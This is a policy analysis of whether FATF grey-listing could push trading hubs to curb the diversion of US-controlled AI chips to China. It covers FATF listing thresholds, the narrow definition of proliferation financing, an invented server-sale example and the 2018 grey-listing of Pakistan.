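# FATF grey-listing as pressure on countries through which AI chips are diverted

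## The FATF, its grey list and the diversion of AI chips

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction, and reviews how well countries meet them. The G7 governments founded it in 1989, and its secretariat is in Paris. Three times a year, the FATF publishes two lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Governments work hard to stay off even the milder one, commonly called the grey list.

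The United States restricts who may buy the most powerful AI chips, but some of these chips reach forbidden buyers, mainly in China, through third countries. The threat of grey-listing might push those countries to police the trade harder, though this is far from obvious, since the FATF deals with illicit money and has no mandate over semiconductors.

### Members, regional bodies and evaluations

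The FATF has about forty members. Most are large economies, including the United States, China, Japan and India, and two are regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are also members. US officials regard all four as places where chips are diverted, so possible targets of a listing take part in decisions on listing.

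Countries outside this core belong to one of nine regional bodies, which apply the same standards and review their own members. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), for example, belongs to the body for the Middle East and North Africa. The FATF (2026) counts more than 200 jurisdictions in its global network, which includes the regional bodies' members. It says "jurisdictions" because territories such as the British Virgin Islands have their own financial laws. Member delegations decide on listings at the plenary, which meets in February, June and October.

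The review is called a mutual evaluation. Specialists from other governments and international bodies, including lawyers, bank supervisors and police investigators, read a country's laws, spend some weeks there interviewing officials and bankers, and write a report for the plenary to debate and adopt. They rate technical compliance, which is whether the required laws exist, and effectiveness, which is how well the country achieves 11 defined outcomes in practice, such as convicting launderers and confiscating their money. A country can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a law may require companies to register their true owners while no official checks the register.

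Evaluations come years apart. A new round began producing reports in December 2025, and the FATF (2026) adopted those on Austria, Italy and Singapore in February 2026. Singapore's next full evaluation is therefore years away, and anyone who wanted to use the ordinary cycle to put pressure on it would have to wait until then. After a poor evaluation, a country normally gets an observation period to fix the problems, and the plenary can list it if it does not.

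### The grey list and the black list

The grey list is formally called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". Each government on it has agreed an action plan with the FATF, with deadlines, and reports on its progress until the plenary is satisfied. The June edition of the FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) listed 22 jurisdictions, including Kuwait, Vietnam, Kenya, Lebanon and Monaco. In October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco.

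The black list, which is much shorter and harsher than the grey list, is for countries that the FATF considers dangerous to the financial system and usually unwilling or unable to carry out their plans. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which reproduces a notice from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, lists Iran, North Korea and Burma as its three members. The FATF calls on all countries to apply countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, which can include limits on business with their banks. For Burma, it asks for enhanced due diligence, meaning that banks should check more carefully than usual who really owns a company, where the money in a payment came from and what it is for.

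The FATF asks for none of this against a grey-listed country. Grey-listing brings no official sanctions, as U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, points out. The FATF (2026) stated alongside its June list that it does not call for enhanced due diligence and that its standards do not provide for banks cutting off entire classes of customers. It does ask other countries to take the listing into account when they assess risk, and all the harm that grey-listing does to a country stems from that request.

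### Where the cost comes from

Suppose a furniture maker in Hanoi buys machinery from a supplier in Ohio and must pay in dollars. The furniture maker's bank has no branch in the United States, so it makes the payment through an account it holds at a large bank in New York. This arrangement is called correspondent banking, and most banks in smaller financial centres depend on it for foreign trade. The New York bank doesn't deal directly with the furniture maker, so it relies on the Hanoi bank's checks on its customer. If those checks prove worthless, the New York bank's own regulators may fine it heavily.

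When the FATF grey-lists Vietnam, it tells the New York bank that Vietnam's system of checks has serious gaps. The bank can then ask for more documents, which slows payments, or charge more. It can also close a small account that no longer earns enough to justify the risk. Investors and lenders may make the same calculation about the country as a whole. Scholars call this market enforcement, in which private firms impose the penalty and the FATF only supplies the information.

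The FATF's grey list carries no legal restriction of its own, but official guidance and EU law add to the pressure on listed countries. In October, FinCEN told US institutions that they should consider the FATF's position on these countries when reviewing their own policies, according to Newsroom America. The European Commission has a mandate to identify high-risk countries outside the EU, according to its *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level*, and EU law requires banks to apply extra checks to dealings with the countries it names. The Commission's list mostly follows the FATF's, so a grey-listed country can become subject to these checks too.

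Grey-listing is an awkward way to put pressure on a hub, because the FATF officially discourages the response that would hurt the hub most, which is foreign banks ending their business there. The FATF also does not set the size of the penalty, and banks may well treat a rich and profitable hub more gently than a poor country with the same faults.

### Accelerators and the US export rules

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic behind modern AI, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the best known. Developers link thousands of these chips to train a model and then need more to run it for users. Nvidia's Hopper generation includes the H200. The next generation, Blackwell, is considerably faster.

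The United States has controlled exports of such chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and grants the licences. It classifies chips mainly by "total processing performance" (TPP), which is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H200 does almost 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000.

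China is the main target, though the ban is no longer total. For years BIS presumed that it would refuse any licence for these chips. Since January, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has decided case by case on chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, but the leading Blackwell chips are not. The exporter must show that the exports will not make American customers wait longer, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of those to US customers, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. The concession applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes refusal for re-exports to China from a third country, so a reseller in Kuala Lumpur does not benefit.

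This licensed trade has been erratic. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the United States approved the sale to China of over 879,000 chips made by Nvidia and AMD, but the records, which a House committee published, label the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. It then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has restricted imports, and around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. Legal sales probably reduce demand for smuggled chips less than the number of approvals suggests, and buyers who want Blackwell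 chips cannot get them this way.

Congress may soon write the Blackwell ban into law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported a group of chip bills. One of them would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The bill had not become law by 4 December.

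In May 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirement for advanced chips covers companies headquartered in China even when the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes this as closing an ambiguity. In July the United States loosened its rules for the UAE, which the FATF had grey-listed from 2022 to 2024. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives UAE government agencies and a set of approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence, while other buyers there still need one.

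The largest change came on 19 November. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. BIS added that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower standing in the US export-control system. The United States can therefore already threaten these governments without anyone else's agreement. None of the five countries, nor the UAE, was on the FATF's grey list in June.

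The November rule also covers renting computing power. BIS had held since 2009 that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent restricted chips in a foreign data centre. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply such a company with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold applies to linked sites taken together. If the rule works, some companies that used to rent may turn to smuggled chips.

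### How a chip goes astray

Diversion starts with a sale that looks lawful. A company in a trading hub orders servers full of accelerators and names itself, or a local data centre, as the final user. After the supplier ships the servers, the company sells them on, perhaps through a second firm set up for the purpose, and a freight agent sends them towards China under a vague or false description. Hubs suit this well because huge volumes of goods pass through them, often through free zones where customs officers inspect little. Servers are also small for their value, and one with eight accelerators can cost several hundred thousand dollars.

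Money moves the other way, from the real buyer to the intermediary and then to the supplier, and much of it goes through banks, which is why the FATF's work is relevant to the chip trade. A bank that knew who owned the intermediary, and asked why a firm with three employees was buying $50 million of servers, might catch the scheme before customs did. The sums can be very large. US officials confirmed in November 2026 that they were investigating the chip buyer Megaspeed (*US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports*, The Express Tribune, 2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, with some of the chips possibly ending up in China.

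But the rule that a diverter breaks is American. Unless the hub has its own law against re-exporting such goods, the resale may be legal there, and the local police and banks have no offence to look for. A government could meet every FATF standard and still do nothing to stop the trade.

### Five claims that must all hold

Five conditions must all hold for grey-listing to reduce diversion. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in three. A government may give way before it is listed, but only if it believes that the FATF would act and that the listing would hurt.

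1. The FATF can and will list a hub over chip diversion. Its written standards and procedures bear on whether it can. The history of contested listings, in which members had political reasons to protect or punish a country, is the best guide to whether it will.

2. Listing costs the hub money. Economists have compared capital flows, payments and banking links before and after countries joined the list. Many of the countries on it are far poorer than Singapore, so their experience may not carry over.

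3. The cost changes what the hub's government enforces. Studies of new laws, prosecutions and penalties in listed countries bear on this, as does the UAE's time on the list, the closest example of a rich trading hub under this kind of pressure.

4. That enforcement reaches chip shipments. The evidence here is indirect. Trade records can reveal whether restricted goods kept flowing to Russia through hubs while they were grey-listed, and investigations of chip diversion give some idea of which routes and payments a stricter government would have to catch.

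5. It does so in time. The dates of past listings give the interval from the first warning to a change in practice, which can then be set against the life of a chip generation. Nvidia brings out a new one every year or two, and a hub that tightens its checks four years after the FATF takes up its case will be guarding different chips.

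## What the FATF's rules allow a country to be listed for

The FATF cannot list a country just for letting AI chips through to China, because its rules do not require countries to police that trade. A transit country might still be grey-listed partly because of chips, if the payments behind the trade exposed failures that the FATF does assess, such as banks not asking who owns a customer. The likelihood of this depends mostly on how the FATF's ratings add up to a listing and on a few definitions.

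### From a poor evaluation to the list

For technical compliance, assessors grade a country's laws against each of the FATF's 40 Recommendations, its basic standards, as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For effectiveness, they grade each of the 11 outcomes as high, substantial, moderate or low. The listing rules treat partially compliant and non-compliant the same, so "poor" below means either grade.

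The FATF (2024) sends a country to its International Co-operation Review Group, the committee that recommends listings to the plenary, if the marks meet any one of four tests:

- poor marks on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations
- poor marks on three or more of six core Recommendations
- low or moderate effectiveness on nine or more of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low
- low effectiveness on six or more outcomes

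The six core Recommendations require a country to criminalise money laundering (Recommendation 3) and terrorist financing (5), and to freeze terrorists' assets (6). They also require banks to identify their customers (10), keep records (11) and report suspicious transactions (20). Company ownership and the financing of weapons of mass destruction have their own Recommendations outside the core group, so a country that fails both adds only two to its count towards 15.

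A government could get poor marks on 14 Recommendations (two of them core), low marks on five outcomes and moderate marks on three more, and still not meet any of these tests for listing. It would instead go into "enhanced follow-up", in which experts from other countries analyse its progress after three years.

The figures come from the October 2024 edition of the FATF's Procedures, its rulebook for evaluations and listings. A later edition is dated December 2025 (FATF, 2022), and the FATF amended the text again in June 2026, so a delegation preparing a case would need to check the thresholds against the current edition. The FATF (2022) still describes, in its summary of the June edition, a six-year evaluation cycle, three years for countries to fix what the assessors found, and lists aimed at the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system.

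A country that meets a threshold has an observation period, generally 12 months, to work through a "roadmap" of key actions drawn from its evaluation. A Joint Group, a panel of officials responsible for the country's region, then examines the results. If the Joint Group finds that the country has largely done the work, it proposes ending the review. Otherwise it writes a revised roadmap with deadlines, and the FATF asks the government for a high-level political commitment to carry it out. The FATF names the country publicly once the plenary adopts that roadmap.

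Grey-listing formally involves the country's agreement, but a government that refused would probably make things worse for itself. When a government will not commit, or commits and then makes too little progress, the FATF can ask its members to have their banks apply extra checks, and then call for countermeasures. Ghosh and Strohecker (2026), in *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, reported that the October plenary warned Vietnam about its slow progress on reform. The harsher statements need consensus in the plenary, however, so a government with powerful allies may expect never to face them.

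### How wealthy hubs fare

The review group actively reviews only some of the countries that meet a threshold, giving priority to those whose weaknesses could significantly affect the international financial system. A country has priority if it is an FATF member, if the World Bank classes it as high-income (unless it has two banks or fewer), or if its financial sector is large, as measured by broad money (roughly the cash and bank deposits in the economy) of more than $10 billion. Countries that meet none of these conditions stay in a pool monitored by their regional body, though the review group can move one into active review at any time.

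The rules are more lenient for countries that the United Nations classes as least developed. Such a country can go into the pool even with more than $10 billion of broad money, if the review group agrees by consensus that it poses no significant risk. If it does come under active review, it normally gets two years of observation instead of one.

The UAE and the five countries that BIS singled out in November would all have priority. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil are FATF members, and Thailand's broad money is many times the $10 billion threshold. The UAE is not a member in its own right, but it is a high-income country. The rule therefore doesn't protect rich hubs, and if anything it directs the FATF's attention towards them. The FATF has listed wealthy jurisdictions, including Monaco, which was on the grey list until October, and Kuwait, which it added in February 2026.

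It is much harder to get a rich hub over a listing threshold in the first place. A government with money and good lawyers can pass the required laws before the assessors arrive, and so avoid meeting the two tests that count poor laws. Poor effectiveness is harder to hide, but a country meets those thresholds only if it falls short on nearly every measure or does very badly on more than half.

The evaluation calendar is a further obstacle in Singapore's case, though the FATF can return to a country between evaluations. A member normally reports after three years on the key actions in its roadmap, and the FATF may raise concerns publicly if the member has not completed them. The plenary can also order a re-examination of a country that has significantly weakened its laws or enforcement since its evaluation, but this power doesn't cover a hub that never policed chips, because it had no chip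 enforcement to weaken. A government that wanted faster action against Singapore over chips would have to nominate it.

### Nomination without waiting for an evaluation

Any delegation to the FATF or to one of its regional bodies can nominate a country for review. Pakistan returned to the grey list in 2018 through such a nomination. The delegation must have what the FATF calls "direct and specific knowledge" of the problem, which must fit at least one of four grounds.

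One ground is a substantial threat or risk of money laundering, terrorist financing or proliferation financing. The FATF adds that the threat should be likely to meet the criteria for review that apply to evaluation results. A delegation relying on this ground would therefore have to argue that the hub would fail an evaluation held now. That is hard to argue about a country whose evaluation the plenary has just adopted, unless the country passed very narrowly.

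A delegation can also point to laws that appear not to comply with important parts of the standards, leaving serious vulnerabilities, but this would not work against a hub that has copied the FATF's model laws. Another ground is backtracking, meaning that the country has lowered its commitment or substantially weakened its system since its evaluation. This would apply only if a hub did something drastic, such as closing its company register to investigators.

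The remaining ground, a consistent failure to provide adequate international cooperation on illicit finance, looks the most useful for listing a country over chip diversion. It has no numerical threshold and doesn't depend on evaluation marks. If American prosecutors had asked a hub ten times for the bank records of suspected chip smugglers and received nothing, the United States could present that record to the FATF. One refusal would not be enough, and the requests would have to concern laundering or another subject within the FATF's remit.

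The nominating delegation must write to the secretariat at least a month before the review group next meets, give its reasons and attach supporting material, such as concrete cases. It may draw on the work of other international groups, for example on tax transparency or bank supervision. If the plenary accepts the nomination, the country goes into active review without an observation period. Nomination could therefore save a year or more compared with a failed evaluation, and it also avoids the wait for the evaluation itself.

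But a nomination is easier to block than a review that has already begun after a failed evaluation. The FATF works by consensus, and if the plenary cannot agree, the status quo stands. The members accusing a nominated country therefore need consensus to start a review, whereas the allies of a country already in review after a failed evaluation need consensus to stop it.

If the United States nominated Thailand and the Joint Group agreed by consensus to support the nomination, the plenary would need consensus to change that proposal, so disagreement there would leave it in place. If the Joint Group split, the question would go to the full review group. If that group also split, the question would go to the plenary, where a lasting disagreement would mean no action against Thailand. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether a few officials on a regional panel object. China is a member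 of the FATF, and its government has no obvious reason to help the United States enforce an embargo on Chinese companies.

### What counts as proliferation financing

In everyday speech, proliferation financing means paying for the spread of weapons of mass destruction. At first sight, it is the obvious category for chip diversion. One reason the United States gave for introducing its chip controls in 2022 was that China could use computers built with the chips to design weapons, including nuclear weapons. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, also obliges every state to control the export and transshipment of materials related to weapons of mass destruction, as well as the funds and services behind that trade. An American delegation could cite both to argue that a hub that lets AI chips through to China is failing to stop proliferation financing.

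The FATF's binding standards are much narrower than this. The FATF (2012) adopted its current Recommendations in February 2012 and last amended them in June 2026. Recommendation 7, the main one on this subject, requires countries to freeze without delay the assets of people and organisations that the Security Council has designated under its resolutions on weapons of mass destruction, and to ensure that nobody provides them with funds or other assets. Since 2020, Recommendation 1 has also required governments and banks to assess their proliferation financing risk, but the FATF defines that as the risk that someone breaches or evades the sanctions in Recommendation 7, or that the country fails to apply them. Resolution 1540 imposes wider duties that are binding under international law, but the FATF does not assess countries on whether they control exports.

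The test of effectiveness is just as narrow. Immediate Outcome 11, which covers proliferation, measures how well a country implements the UN's targeted financial sanctions, according to FIU Latvia's *FATF Report highlights major gaps in global response to Proliferation Financing* (2025).

These sanctions respond to the weapons programmes of North Korea and Iran. The sanctions on Iran were close to expiring in 2025 when Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 nuclear deal's "snapback" procedure, and the UN measures returned at the end of September. Russia and China reject the move as invalid, so governments now disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force. In June 2026 the FATF still cited proliferation financing risk among its reasons for keeping Iran on the black list, according to *FATF Public Statements* (2026), a summary by Malta's financial intelligence unit, the FIAU.

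The return of these sanctions makes a hub's dealings with Iran riskier, but it hardly affects chips bound for China. The Security Council has no sanctions programme against China, which could veto one. Even if an AI company in Shenzhen is on an American blacklist and works for the Chinese military, a bank in a hub can handle its payments without breaching Recommendation 7, provided the company is neither on a UN list nor acting for someone who is. Breaking another country's export controls is not proliferation financing under the FATF's binding rules.

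A chip sale could fall within the rules if the real buyer were someone the UN had designated. If a North Korean procurement agent used a front company to buy a rack of servers, the hub would have a duty to stop the sale, because the ban on providing assets to anyone designated covers goods as well as money. Such cases may well occur, but the main flow of diverted chips goes to Chinese companies, and a hub could stop every North Korean purchase without reducing that flow.

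### The June 2025 report on sanctions evasion

The FATF's June 2025 report, *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes*, is a study of methods, based on cases that governments pooled to help banks and investigators recognise new ones. It describes evaders who work through intermediaries, hide who owns a company, exploit shipping and pay in cryptocurrency. Chip diverters and buyers of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) use much the same methods. A bank that trained its staff on the report would probably get better at noticing suspicious server purchases.

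The report creates no obligation to do so. Assessors rate countries against the Recommendations and the accompanying Methodology, and the report, as a study of methods, changes neither. A&O Shearman's *FATF report identifies vulnerabilities in counter proliferation financing* (2025) lists updating the understanding of threats and methods among its four recommendations for further work by the FATF itself. A delegation might quote the report to argue that a hub should have known about a risk, but the report would not make a lawful resale a breach of the standards.

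A poor rating on Outcome 11, which covers proliferation financing, is common and does a country serious harm only when it comes on top of many other poor ratings. The report's most quoted finding is that only 16 per cent of the countries assessed had high or substantial effectiveness on this outcome, as FIU Latvia recounts. The other 84 per cent were rated moderate or low, and most of them are not on the grey list.

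### Smuggling, fraud and forgery

Money laundering is a better way to connect chips with the FATF's rules. Laundering means disguising or handling the proceeds of an earlier crime, which lawyers call the predicate offence. Recommendation 3 requires countries to treat a wide range of serious crimes as predicate offences, which must include smuggling, fraud and forgery. A chip diverter may commit all three, for example by forging an end-user certificate, deceiving the supplier with it, and exporting the servers under a false customs declaration.

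If the hub treats any of this as a crime, the money from the resale may be criminal proceeds, and all of the FATF's money-laundering rules apply to it. Banks must report suspicions, and prosecutors should charge people and confiscate the profits. These duties don't depend on UN sanctions or a link to weapons. Singapore, for example, has already brought fraud charges against people who allegedly lied to server suppliers.

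The weakness is that each country defines these offences under its own law, and export-control violations are not a category on the FATF's list. One transit country may define smuggling as moving goods in or out in breach of its customs rules. If it has no rule against re-exporting accelerators, doing so with a truthful declaration is not smuggling. Another may define fraud as requiring that the victim lose money, and a supplier that was paid in full for its servers has arguably lost none. In a free zone, the goods may never formally enter the country.

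American law does not fill the gap automatically. Under the FATF's rules, a country must treat a crime committed abroad as a predicate offence if it was a crime there and would also have been one at home. A hub with no chip controls can argue that breaking the American ones would not have been a crime on its own territory. If it adopts its own controls, as Malaysia has done with a permit rule for American AI chips, diverters who break those controls commit a local offence, and a government that never traces their money becomes easier to criticise. Perversely, a hub that legislates against diversion gives the FATF more to judge it on than a hub that does nothing.

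The FATF's current politics help the fraud argument only a little. Fraud is a priority of the UK presidency, which runs from July 2026 to June 2028, but the FATF describes the problem as a "fraud epidemic" that includes scam compounds, the guarded sites where workers cheat victims online. Delegations focused on people who lose their savings may not see a false certificate given to a server manufacturer as the same problem.

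### Company ownership and help for foreign investigators

Recommendation 24 requires countries to ensure that their authorities can quickly obtain accurate, up-to-date information on who really owns and controls a company. This matters for chips because diverters tend to work through newly formed firms with stand-in directors. The requirement applies whatever the firm trades in, so a hub whose register is full of false owners fails the FATF's standard even if it has no export controls.

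When the FATF removed Bulgaria from the grey list, the reforms it credited included keeping the information in the ownership register accurate and up to date, and improving investigations and prosecutions of money laundering in line with the country's risks. Similar demands on a trading hub would make diversion harder, but only as a side effect. A diverter who registered a company under his own name would comply fully with Recommendation 24 even if he shipped servers to Shenzhen.

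The rules on cooperation with foreign investigators have a comparable limit. Recommendation 37 requires countries to help each other with evidence in cases of laundering and the crimes behind it, and Recommendation 40 covers less formal exchanges, such as those between financial intelligence units. US law allows a laundering charge over the proceeds of goods smuggled out of the United States, so an American prosecutor can ask a hub for help in a laundering case, which the FATF's rules cover. The hub may still require that the conduct be a crime in both countries before it searches an office, seizes bank records or uses other coercive powers. It should not refuse simply because its own law categorizes or names the crime differently.

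BIS also sends officers abroad to check whether controlled goods are still where the buyer said they would be. A visit to a data centre may be more useful for tracing chips than a bank statement, but no FATF Recommendation obliges a hub to admit the officers, so it could turn them all away without hurting its record with the FATF. American officials who wanted to use the cooperation ground for a nomination would do better to collect cases in which a hub refused requests about money.

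### One server sale, marked by the FATF's rules

Kestrel Trading is an invented company in an invented hub that has copied the FATF's model laws but has no controls on chips. Kestrel buys 40 servers for $14 million, or $350,000 each, and signs a statement that they will stay in a local data centre. Six weeks later it sells them for $19 million to a buyer in Shenzhen who is on no UN list. Its freight agent declares them as "computer parts". The company register names the real owner's cousin as the owner, and Kestrel's bank never asked further.

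| Recommendation | What it requires | What the Kestrel sale exposes | Effect on the hub's marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand the country's main illicit-finance risks | The national risk assessment ignores trade in electronics | Small, unless assessors consider this a major risk |
| 3 | Treat the proceeds of smuggling, fraud and forgery as launderable | Nothing, since the law already does so | None |
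| 7 | Freeze the assets of people on UN proliferation lists | Nothing, since the buyer is on no list | None |
| 10 | Make banks identify real owners and understand their customers' business | The bank accepted the cousin | None on the law; some on how well banks apply it |
| 11 | Make banks keep records | Nothing, if the bank kept its files | None |
| 20 | Make banks report suspected criminal proceeds | The bank reported nothing | None on the law; some on how well banks apply it |
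| 24 | Keep accurate information on company owners | The register names the wrong person | A poor mark if nobody has to verify entries |
| 30 and 31 | Give investigators the duty and powers to follow criminal money | Police never looked at the payments | None on the law; some on laundering cases in practice |
| 37 and 40 | Help foreign investigators | Depends on how the hub answers an American request | Serious only if it refuses repeatedly |

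The sale does little damage to the hub's marks for technical compliance. The hub might get one poor mark, for a register that nobody verifies, but listing requires 15 poor marks, or three on core recommendations. Recommendations 3, 10, 11 and 20 are all core and relevant to the sale, but the hub keeps its good marks on them because technical compliance measures what the law requires. A bank's failure to follow a good law counts against the hub's effectiveness instead.

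Money from diverted chips can affect a country's ratings on at most eight of the 11 effectiveness outcomes. These cover the country's understanding of its risks, international cooperation, supervision of banks, supervision of other professions such as company-formation agents, company ownership, financial intelligence, laundering prosecutions and confiscation. Two of the other outcomes concern terrorism, and the third concerns proliferation but covers only UN sanctions. Even if chip money lowered all eight ratings to low or moderate, the hub would be one short of the nine such ratings that trigger a review, although six low ratings would also trigger one.

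84 per cent of countries already have low or moderate effectiveness on proliferation sanctions. A hub in that group would need eight more low or moderate ratings, with at least two of the nine low, to meet the threshold. Its whole system would still have to be in poor shape. One bank's mistake over $19 million would barely affect the ratings of a financial centre that handles trillions, because assessors look for patterns and give most weight to the country's largest risks. Hundreds of cases like Kestrel over several years might lower a few outcomes from substantial to moderate.

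Chips are more likely to matter for a borderline country. A weaker hub might have seven outcomes rated low or moderate, two of them low, with its ratings for company ownership and financial intelligence still in doubt. Many documented server cases could lower both ratings and bring the total to nine. Before an evaluation, the assessors ask other governments about the country's risks and how well it cooperates, so the United States could submit its chip cases then without needing anyone's consensus. The assessors would have many other contributions to consider and could give this one little weight.

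### What a listing could require of a hub

Chip diversion could also enter the process later, through the action plan of a hub under review for general weaknesses. When the Joint Group revises the roadmap after the observation period, it may add actions and take account of changes in the country's risks. It could ask the hub to verify the owners of companies trading in high-value electronics, or to investigate laundering linked to smuggling through its free zones. Either action would affect some chip diverters, and the hub would have to complete it to the FATF's satisfaction before leaving the list.

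It is less clear how far such demands could go. The FATF expects a roadmap to concentrate on actions that bring a country into line with its standards, and none of those standards comes close to requiring a country to license chip exports. The hub's delegation would object, probably with support from others that did not want the FATF to take on customs enforcement. The United States would have a better chance with a demand that did not mention chips but still covered the people who trade them.

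The FATF could rewrite its standards so that proliferation financing covered dual-use goods or evasion of national export controls. Its mandate doesn't rule this out, but its members would have to agree, including China and the hubs. Many other governments would also hesitate to turn one country's trade restrictions into a global duty, since they might dislike the next restriction. The UK presidency's priorities are fraud, risk-based supervision and information sharing, so there is little sign of an attempt before mid-2028.

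A new standard would also take time to apply to any country. The FATF judges each country by the rules in force when its written submission on its laws is due. A country whose report goes to the plenary in February 2029 would be judged by the standards as they stood on 1 November 2027. For countries evaluated earlier, the FATF would first apply the new rule at their next follow-up report, normally three years after their evaluation, and would check only whether they had changed their laws.

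## How contested listing decisions have gone

In 2018 the FATF grey-listed Pakistan at the request of the United States, after several members first objected. Since 2022 it has turned down every request to list Russia. A request to list a trading hub over AI chips would probably fail, as the requests to list Russia did, because China and other members would have their own interests to protect. Much of the evidence about these decisions comes from unnamed diplomats because the plenary meets in private.

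### How many objections block a listing

The plenary can treat silence as consensus. A source told the Indian reporter Smita Sharma that when Pakistan's nomination came up in February 2018, the president asked whether anyone objected and every delegation stayed silent. A government can therefore let a listing through without openly supporting it.

Accounts differ on how many objections block a listing. ThePrint, an Indian news site, put the number at three. The law firm Kirkland & Ellis (2018) wrote that the motion against Pakistan needed two of its three opponents to drop their objections, which implies that it takes two objections to block a listing. The Kyiv Independent reported that blacklisting Russia required all 40 members to agree. These figures come from journalists and lawyers, not the FATF, so a threshold of two or three is only a working assumption.

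The number of objections needed to block a nomination matters because China in effect has two seats. The FATF (2026) lists Hong Kong as a separate member, and its delegation is very unlikely to vote against Beijing. China can therefore block a nomination without an ally if two objections are enough, but needs one more if the threshold is three. That objection could come from Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil. Thailand and Vietnam have no seats, and the UAE is represented only through the Gulf Cooperation Council.

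FATF membership helps a country much less once it has failed its evaluation. Türkiye was a member throughout its time on the grey list, which ended in June 2024, and South Africa was a member when the FATF listed it in February 2023. Objections matter most when a government asks for a listing outside the ordinary evaluation cycle, as happened with Pakistan and Russia.

### Pakistan, 2018 to 2022

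The United States proposed listing Pakistan in early 2018, and Britain, France and Germany soon backed the proposal. They said Pakistan had failed to stop the financing of terrorism. Several groups on the UN's terrorist list raised money there fairly openly. The best known, Lashkar-e-Taiba, had carried out the 2008 attacks on Mumbai, and its founder, Hafiz Saeed, was linked to large charities. The United States also had a wider quarrel with Pakistan, and had suspended security aid that January because it believed Pakistan was sheltering militants who fought in Afghanistan.

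The threat had some effect before the vote. Days before the plenary, Pakistan's president signed an ordinance banning groups on the UN list, including Saeed's charities. But the government let the ordinance lapse later that year. It banned the charities again in February 2019, during another FATF plenary. A suicide bombing in Kashmir a week earlier had also brought Pakistan under heavy Indian pressure, so the FATF alone doesn't explain the second ban.

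The review group discussed Pakistan's nomination for grey-listing on Tuesday 20 February 2018 and could not agree. According to The Hindu, China, Türkiye, Saudi Arabia and the Gulf states objected, and Sharma says Russia did too. Pakistan's foreign minister, Khawaja Asif, announced on Twitter that there was no consensus and that the country had three months' grace (Arab News, *Pakistan avoids spot on global terrorism-financing watch list*, 2018). By Thursday the plenary had approved the nomination.

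In between, the countries behind the motion had divided the objectors among themselves. The United States tried to persuade Saudi Arabia, Germany the Gulf states and India Russia, according to The Hindu's sources. Washington pressed Riyadh hard to drop its objection, a rare disagreement with the Trump administration, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

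China's reasons are less certain. ThePrint reported that India struck a deal with the Chinese delegation, promising to support a greater role for China in the FATF. China was then seeking the vice-presidency, and India publicly congratulated it on winning the post a few days later, which The Wire's *Explained* took as support for the suspicion of a bargain. The Hindu's sources suggested that China wanted to look responsible as the incoming vice-chair. On either account, China dropped its objection for something fairly small. Türkiye may never have dropped its objection. Kirkland & Ellis wrote that it opposed the listing to the end but could not block it alone, whereas ThePrint reported that all three objectors withdrew their objections.

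Pakistan's grey-listing took effect in June 2018, with a plan of 27 actions, most of which required results rather than new laws. Pakistan had to show that its police investigated terrorist financing, that courts punished it severely enough to deter others, and that people on the UN list lost control of their money and of the schools and clinics they ran. The plan also covered smuggled cash and unlicensed money transfers.

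Prosecutions followed slowly. In February 2020, days before an FATF plenary, a court in Lahore sentenced Saeed to five and a half years for terrorist financing. Further convictions added to his sentence, and in January 2021 another Lashkar leader, Zakiur Rehman Lakhvi, was sentenced to five years. Parliament passed more than a dozen laws in 2020, including stricter penalties for money laundering, a law on helping foreign investigators and controls on religious endowments. The FATF added a second plan in June 2021, with seven actions on money laundering, and removed Pakistan from the grey list in October 2022 after inspectors visited.

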